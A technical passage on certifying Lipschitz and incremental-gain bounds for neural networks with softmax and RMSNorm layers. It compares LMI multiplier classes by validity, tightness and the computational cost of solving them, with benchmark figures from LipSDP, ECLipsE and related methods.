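The first constraint limits |p| to |z|/2, and the second then limits |q| to |z|/2. The network's output changes by 2q, so its Lipschitz bound is 1. The LMI gives this bound with equal weights on the two constraints.

A quadratic term in Δx frees S completely. Since ‖Δs‖ ≤ ½‖Δx‖, the constraint

```
ΔxᵀSΔs + ½‖S‖·‖Δx‖² ≥ 0
```

is valid for every matrix S, though the added term makes the LMI harder to satisfy. It can still be worthwhile. For the earlier network with logits x, −x and 0, no multiplier without a quadratic term in Δx certifies less than 0.866, but full-block multipliers get arbitrarily close to 0.75. As shown earlier, RMSNorm offers no such gain when its inputs have a root mean square of at least m.

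### Which classes support which claims

The table assumes unrestricted inputs and leaves out the tiny freedom due to ε. Where the layers differ, the entry names the layer.

| Multiplier class | About zero | About another equilibrium x* | Between any two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scalar weight per layer and token | valid | valid | valid |
| Sum identity times free linear terms (softmax, layer normalization) | valid | valid | valid |
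| Group constraints for softmax | valid | valid | valid |
| Zames–Falb filter, nonnegative weights | valid | valid | invalid |
| Zames–Falb filter, negative weights | normalization: valid; softmax: limit open | normalization: invalid if x* ≠ 0; softmax: limit open | invalid |
| Token-coupling matrix | valid | only between copies with the same x* | invalid |
| Ordering weights for softmax | valid | only between logits equal at x* | invalid |
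| D and G weights for normalization | valid | only perpendicular to x* | invalid |
| Full-block set | normalization: complete; softmax: open | open | normalization: complete if root mean square ≥ m; softmax: open |

Here a full-block set is complete if the literature or the derivations above describe every valid multiplier.

How negative the filter weights on softmax can be is still an open question. Small negative weights are always admissible, because the product of the shifted output and its input grows quadratically near the resting point and linearly far away, in every direction except a common shift of all logits. This growth is enough to offset a small negative correlation between instants. For three logits with the resting point at zero, the alternating signal from the first view rules out a single weight below about −0.92. A theorem would have to give the exact limit for each n and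 each x*.

Completing the softmax entry for differences would require either a tractable test of the full-block condition over all softmax Jacobians or a proof that no efficient test exists. Around a fixed x*, a multiplier only has to hold for pairs of inputs that include x*, so the complete set of valid multipliers may be larger.

The derivation also allows filters that include a quadratic term in Δx. It is doubtful that their memory helps, because both input signals are arbitrary and the average Jacobian can jump from any value to any other between two instants. A single loop whose incremental gain bound can be proved with such a filter, but not with any memoryless full-block multiplier, would show that it does. A theorem that every such filter can be replaced by a memoryless multiplier would rule out such a loop.

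## What each multiplier class costs in the size of the matrix inequality

Enlarging the class of valid multipliers never makes the best certificate worse, because the original multipliers remain available, but finding that certificate can take too much computation. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of scalar unknowns, the side length of the main LMI, and the extra constraints that keep the multiplier valid. In LipSDP, the unknowns are ρ and the diagonal entries of T, and the only extra constraints require those entries to be nonnegative.

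### How solver time and memory grow

General-purpose LMI solvers use interior-point methods, which typically take a few dozen Newton steps. With p unknowns, each step solves a p × p system of linear equations, which takes about p³ operations and memory for about p² numbers. Setting up the system for a dense LMI of side s takes up to about p²s² + ps³ more operations. Each extra semidefinite constraint adds similar terms, with its own side in place of s, while a sign constraint on a single number adds almost no computation.

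For diagonal multipliers, the solving time depends more on the side of the matrix than on the number of weights. Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP on networks with one hidden layer. With a single weight for the whole layer, the solver took 2.85 seconds for 500 neurons and 473 seconds for 3,000. With one weight per neuron, it took 5.22 and 735 seconds. Six times as many neurons took about 140 to 170 times as long, while at 3,000 neurons, using one weight per neuron instead of a single weight added 55%. The side grows linearly with depth, so the time grows polynomially, not exponentially as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* describes it.

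The choice of multiplier class may leave the main LMI unchanged. In the stability test of Biertümpfel and colleagues, it affects only the multiplier's unknowns and validity constraints. Their example with three scalar functions shows what the tighter bounds cost:

| Multipliers | Bound on the loop's gain | Largest certified slope | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 11.49 | 1.17 | 0.135 s |
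| Full-block, corner test | 7.844 | 1.30 | 0.163 s |
| Full-block, complete set | 6.050 | 1.34 | 0.336 s |

The paper reports the last improvement in the gain bound as 12.87%, but its figures give 22.87%. The complete set can improve on the corner test here because the loop in this example has an instantaneous path. With only three channels, the larger classes take little computation, but the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of channels.

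### Sixteen tokens of width 64

In a feedback loop that applies RMSNorm to 16 tokens of width 64, the RMSNorm layer has 1,024 output coordinates. If the linear part has 64 state variables per token, the state also has 1,024 entries, and the main LMI is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix inequality. The table shows how much each multiplier adds.

| Multiplier | Unknowns | Constraints that keep it valid | Filter states |
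|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per token | 16 | 16 signs | 0 |
| Doubly hyperdominant matrix across tokens | 256 | 32 sums, 240 signs | 0 |
| Zames–Falb filter per token, five steps each way | 176 | 16 sums, 160 signs | 5,120 |
| D and G weights per token | 65,536 | 16 semidefinite, 64 × 64 | 0 |
| Full block per token | 132,096 | 48 semidefinite, 64 × 64 | 0 |
| One joint full block | 2,098,176 | 65,536 semidefinite, 1,024 × 1,024 | 0 |

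For each token, the symmetric matrix D has 2,080 independent entries and the skew-symmetric matrix G has 2,016, for a total of 4,096. A full block for one token is a symmetric 128 × 128 matrix with 8,256 independent entries. It is valid about zero if its lower right block R is negative semidefinite and the constraint holds at the two extreme values of the scale factor κ, so each token needs three semidefinite constraints.

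A joint full block has side 2,048. The simplest sufficient test requires the diagonal blocks of R to be negative semidefinite, treats the 16 scale factors as independent, and checks all 2¹⁶ combinations of their extreme values. Despite its size, this test misses some doubly hyperdominant multipliers because it does not use the fact that all tokens go through the same function.

Since RMSNorm is odd, a diagonally dominant matrix with off-diagonal entries of either sign is also valid. Splitting each off-diagonal entry into a positive and a negative part expresses the absolute values linearly, but raises the number of variables from 256 to 496, and from 176 to 336 for the filter.

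In double precision, a solver that stores the full Newton system uses half a megabyte for 256 unknowns, 34 gigabytes for the D and G weights, 140 gigabytes for the full blocks per token and 35 terabytes for the joint block.

The energy matrix P enlarges the problem more than most of these multipliers do. For 1,024 states, it has 524,800 unknowns, and its Newton system would take 2.2 terabytes. Without some special structure, this loop is therefore too large to solve even with one weight per token, and going from 16 to 256 weights makes hardly any difference. A Lipschitz bound for a network with the same layer and 1,024 inputs has no P and needs only 17 unknowns and an LMI of side 2,048. Solving an LMI of that size is realistic, since Wang and colleagues solved LMIs with about 3,000 rows on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

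### Larger searches that bring little

The full blocks have twice as many unknowns per token as the D and G weights but, as shown earlier, cannot give a better certificate about zero. Between any two inputs whose root mean square is at least m, a full block with 8,256 unknowns per token cannot improve on the single weight, which has one.

For softmax, searching over full-block multipliers can help, but the constraints that keep the multiplier valid take a lot of computation. For 64 logits, the polytope around the softmax Jacobians has 2,017 corners, and each corner gives a 64 × 64 semidefinite constraint. With one full block per query, sixteen queries of 64 logits each need 32,272 of these constraints.

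A few well-chosen group constraints can certify a tighter bound than the full-block multiplier, with far fewer unknowns. In the earlier network with 16 logits and signed sums, two group constraints certified a bound of 1 with two weights, while the full-block multiplier needed 528 unknowns and 121 corners for a bound of about 1.875. Choosing the groups is hard because there are many candidates. For 64 logits there are 2⁶³ − 1 different groups, so a practical method would have to use the weights around the layer to choose them.

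Knowing more about the inputs can also tighten a certificate without adding an unknown. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* derives a slope range for each neuron from the region containing the network's input. For RMSNorm, the lower bound m on the root mean square can likewise tighten the certificate without enlarging the LMI.

### When the LMI shrinks to the number of tokens

The doubly hyperdominant multiplier has the form M ⊗ I, where I is the 64 × 64 identity matrix. Suppose every linear map in the loop also has this form, so it can mix tokens but acts on each of the 64 coordinates separately and identically. If we also choose P = P̂ ⊗ I, the whole LMI matrix becomes L̂ ⊗ I. Its eigenvalues are those of the small matrix L̂, each repeated 64 times, so it is enough to check L̂.

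In the example, this reduces the side from 2,048 to 32. P̂ has 136 unknowns and M has 256, for a total of 392.

Restricting P to the special form loses no generality. If the large LMI holds for some other P, we can evaluate it on vectors in which only the first coordinate of each token is nonzero. The linear maps keep the other coordinates zero, so the result is the small LMI, with the corresponding part of P as P̂.

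The linear maps of a transformer rarely have this form. A typical weight matrix W mixes the coordinates of each token separately. Because RMSNorm commutes with rotations, one can rotate the coordinates of all tokens before and after the layer without changing M ⊗ I. If one rotation makes all the weight matrices diagonal, the LMI splits into 64 LMIs of the small size, which share M. For a single layer between two maps W₀ and W₁, this works if W₀W₀ᵀ and W₁ᵀW₁ commute, but for trained weight matrices they generally do not. The D and G weights do not have the identity factor either, because they are meant to treat directions differently.

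### What a longer filter costs

A Zames–Falb filter has few weights, but it enlarges the state. A filter that spans n steps back and n forward needs n stored values for every coordinate. In the example, n = 5 adds 5,120 states, which increases the side of the LMI from 2,048 to 7,168 and the number of unknowns in P from 524,800 to 18,877,440. If the identity factor is available, the side is 112 and P̂ has 4,656 unknowns.

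Carrasco and colleagues measured what longer filters bring for odd scalar functions. One of their systems is

```
G(z) = 0.1z / (z² − 1.8z + 0.81).
```

| Steps in each direction | Largest certified slope | Unknowns in the energy matrix |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | 0.793 | 3 |
| 1 | 12.996 | 6 |
| 28 | 13.525 | 465 |
| 100 | 13.512 | 5,253 |

Because of the identity factor, the same limits hold for RMSNorm on one token in a loop with a copy of G for each coordinate. The filter's first step multiplies the certified slope by 16, and the next 27 raise it by only 4%. At 100 steps the limit falls slightly, which Carrasco and colleagues attribute to numerical errors in the larger matrices. In another of their examples, going from one step to seven raises the limit by 22%, from 3.135 to 3.830. It therefore makes sense to lengthen the filter gradually and stop when the certificate stops improving.

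### Which weights keep the LMI sparse

The LipSDP matrix for a deep network is mostly zeros. The weights T_k of layer k appear only in the rows of that layer and the one before it, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal. A solver can therefore eliminate one layer at a time. In the form that Syed and Hu use, this starts from Z₁ = I and continues with

```
Z_{k+1} = 2T_k − T_k W_k Z_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ T_k.
```

If every Z_k is positive definite, the weights are feasible and the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WZ⁻¹Wᵀ is a Lipschitz bound. Here W is the weight matrix of the last linear layer and Z is the final matrix in the sequence. Each Z_k is only as large as one layer, and it contains all the information about the earlier layers that is needed for the later ones.

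A multiplier that couples distant layers breaks this pattern. For example, the doubly hyperdominant matrix across all the layer normalizations of GPT-2 small would put entries in blocks far from the diagonal. Z_k would then have to include every layer that is still coupled to a later one, and in the worst case it would be as large as the whole LMI.

Weights across tokens have a similar effect. Suppose the linear part handles all 16 tokens separately. If each token has its own weights and energy matrix, the LMI of side 2,048 splits into 16 LMIs of side 128, which take 256 times fewer operations to factor. If all 240 off-diagonal weights are free, the LMI becomes a single block again. If weights link only neighbouring tokens, a chordal decomposition can replace the large LMI with 15 overlapping blocks of two tokens each. Attention mixes the tokens, so in a full transformer this saving applies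 only to the parts between attention layers.

Splitting too far can also loosen the bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) gives each layer an independent condition, so the time for an eigenvalue decomposition scales with the cube of one layer's width rather than the cube of the total number of neurons. However, the resulting bound is just the product of the spectral norms. The matrices Z_k avoid this loosening because they pass information from each layer to the next.

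### Tightness and time in the scalable LipSDP variants

The following measurements are all for elementwise activations. Fazlyab and colleagues split deep networks into groups of five layers and multiplied the groups' Lipschitz bounds. With one weight per neuron, they could bound a network of 500 layers of 100 neurons in 708 seconds, less time than a single LMI took for 3,000 neurons. Multiplying the bounds loses accuracy because the worst-case directions of consecutive groups may not match.

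More recent methods keep the layers connected. ECLipsE computes the matrices Z_k in order and solves a small semidefinite program for the weights of each layer, so its time grows linearly with depth. ECLipsE-Fast replaces these programs with a formula,

```
T_k = I / ‖W_k Z_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ‖.
```

Syed and Hu generalize the formula. ECLipsE-SN multiplies it by a constant between 0 and 2, while ECLipsE-GC gives each neuron its own weight, based on row sums of the matrix W_kZ_k⁻¹W_kᵀ. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, this lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64 without a semidefinite solver. EP-LipSDP rewrites the full problem as an eigenvalue optimization that has the same optimum and that first-order methods can solve with less memory.

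Wang and colleagues use these methods to bound the incremental gain of a feedback loop. The most direct way is to replace the network with its Lipschitz bound, which is a small-gain test. They propose a reduced LMI that keeps the last two layers explicit and condenses the others into a matrix like Z_k. For 60 layers of 50 neurons, the side falls from about 3,000 to about 110. These are their gain bounds for a plant with five states:

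| Method | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LMI | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Reduced LMI, EP-LipSDP | 7.75 | 7.98 | out of memory |
| Reduced LMI, ECLipsE | 7.90 | 8.18 | over 1 hour |
| Reduced LMI, ECLipsE-GC | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |
| Reduced LMI, ECLipsE-SN | 9.21 | 9.20 | 8.91 |
| Small gain, EP-LipSDP | 9.20 | 9.72 | out of memory |
| Small gain, ECLipsE-GC | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |

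Each column is a different network, so values are comparable only within a column. At 60 layers, the reduced LMI loses less than 1% with EP-LipSDP, while the small-gain test with the same method loses 20%. The full LMI and a version that uses chordal sparsity both ran out of memory at 80 layers. In a spacecraft docking example with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the bounds were 1.15 for the full LMI, 1.23 for the reduced one and 1.79 for small gain. How a method connects the network to the rest of the loop can therefore matter more than how accurately it computes the network's Lipschitz bound.

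ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE-SN carry over to coupled layers because they use the same weight for every neuron in a layer, as softmax and RMSNorm require. If the layer has slopes in [0, β], moving the factor β into the next linear map lets the formulas apply unchanged. ECLipsE and ECLipsE-GC use unequal weights within a layer and would give invalid bounds. Unfortunately, ECLipsE-SN gave the loosest bounds in nearly all of Wang and colleagues' tests. For coupled layers, though, the full LMI would also have to use equal weights and would lose some of its advantage.

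Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, question whether the semidefinite program is worth its cost at all. Multiplying the input weights of a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the network, but it changes the product of the spectral norms. For a three-layer MNIST network of width 100, they searched for the scaling with the smallest product:

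| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 26.78 | not reported |
| Norm product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. But it does not work for softmax or RMSNorm, because scaling the coordinates of their input separately changes the output in a way that no later scaling can undo. The single-weight constraint permits only scaling the whole vector by a common factor, which cancels in the norm product.

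Kuang and colleagues also point out a limit that no incremental multiplier class can overcome. They construct one-hidden-layer networks with d neurons whose true Lipschitz constant ranges from zero to a multiple of d, depending only on the biases. LipSDP ignores the biases, so its bound must hold for the worst-case biases. For such networks, bounds on the inputs of each layer can help more than a larger multiplier.

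### What a test on coupled layers would have to measure

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these multiplier classes on softmax, layer normalization or RMSNorm. A fair comparison would require every method to certify the same property. A certificate with D and G weights proves stability about one point, so its gain bound is not comparable with an incremental gain from the single weight. The comparison would also need to use the same input bounds for every method and include the time spent deriving them.

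Tests should vary the number of tokens and the width separately, because a test at only one shape could understate how many weights either class needs at other shapes. Sixteen tokens of width 64 and 64 tokens of width 16 both have 1,024 coordinates and give an LMI of the same side. But going from the first shape to the second reduces the D and G weights from 65,536 to 16,384 and raises the cross-token weights from 256 to 4,096.

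Measuring tightness requires a lower bound on the true value, for instance from a search for bad inputs. Without one, a small improvement could mean either that the multiplier is weak or that the certified bound was already nearly exact. It would also help to start with systems whose only nonlinearity is the coupled layer, so that the product of queries and keys cannot obscure a difference between softmax multipliers.

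Reports should give peak memory and total time. Wang and colleagues, for example, give the time of one run at the final gain value and leave out the search that found it. Running out of memory should be recorded separately from a finding that no valid weights exist, since only the latter is evidence about the multiplier class. Each reported certificate also needs a check that its LMI and all its validity constraints hold. For the joint full block in the example above, that would mean checking 65,536 matrices of side 1,024.
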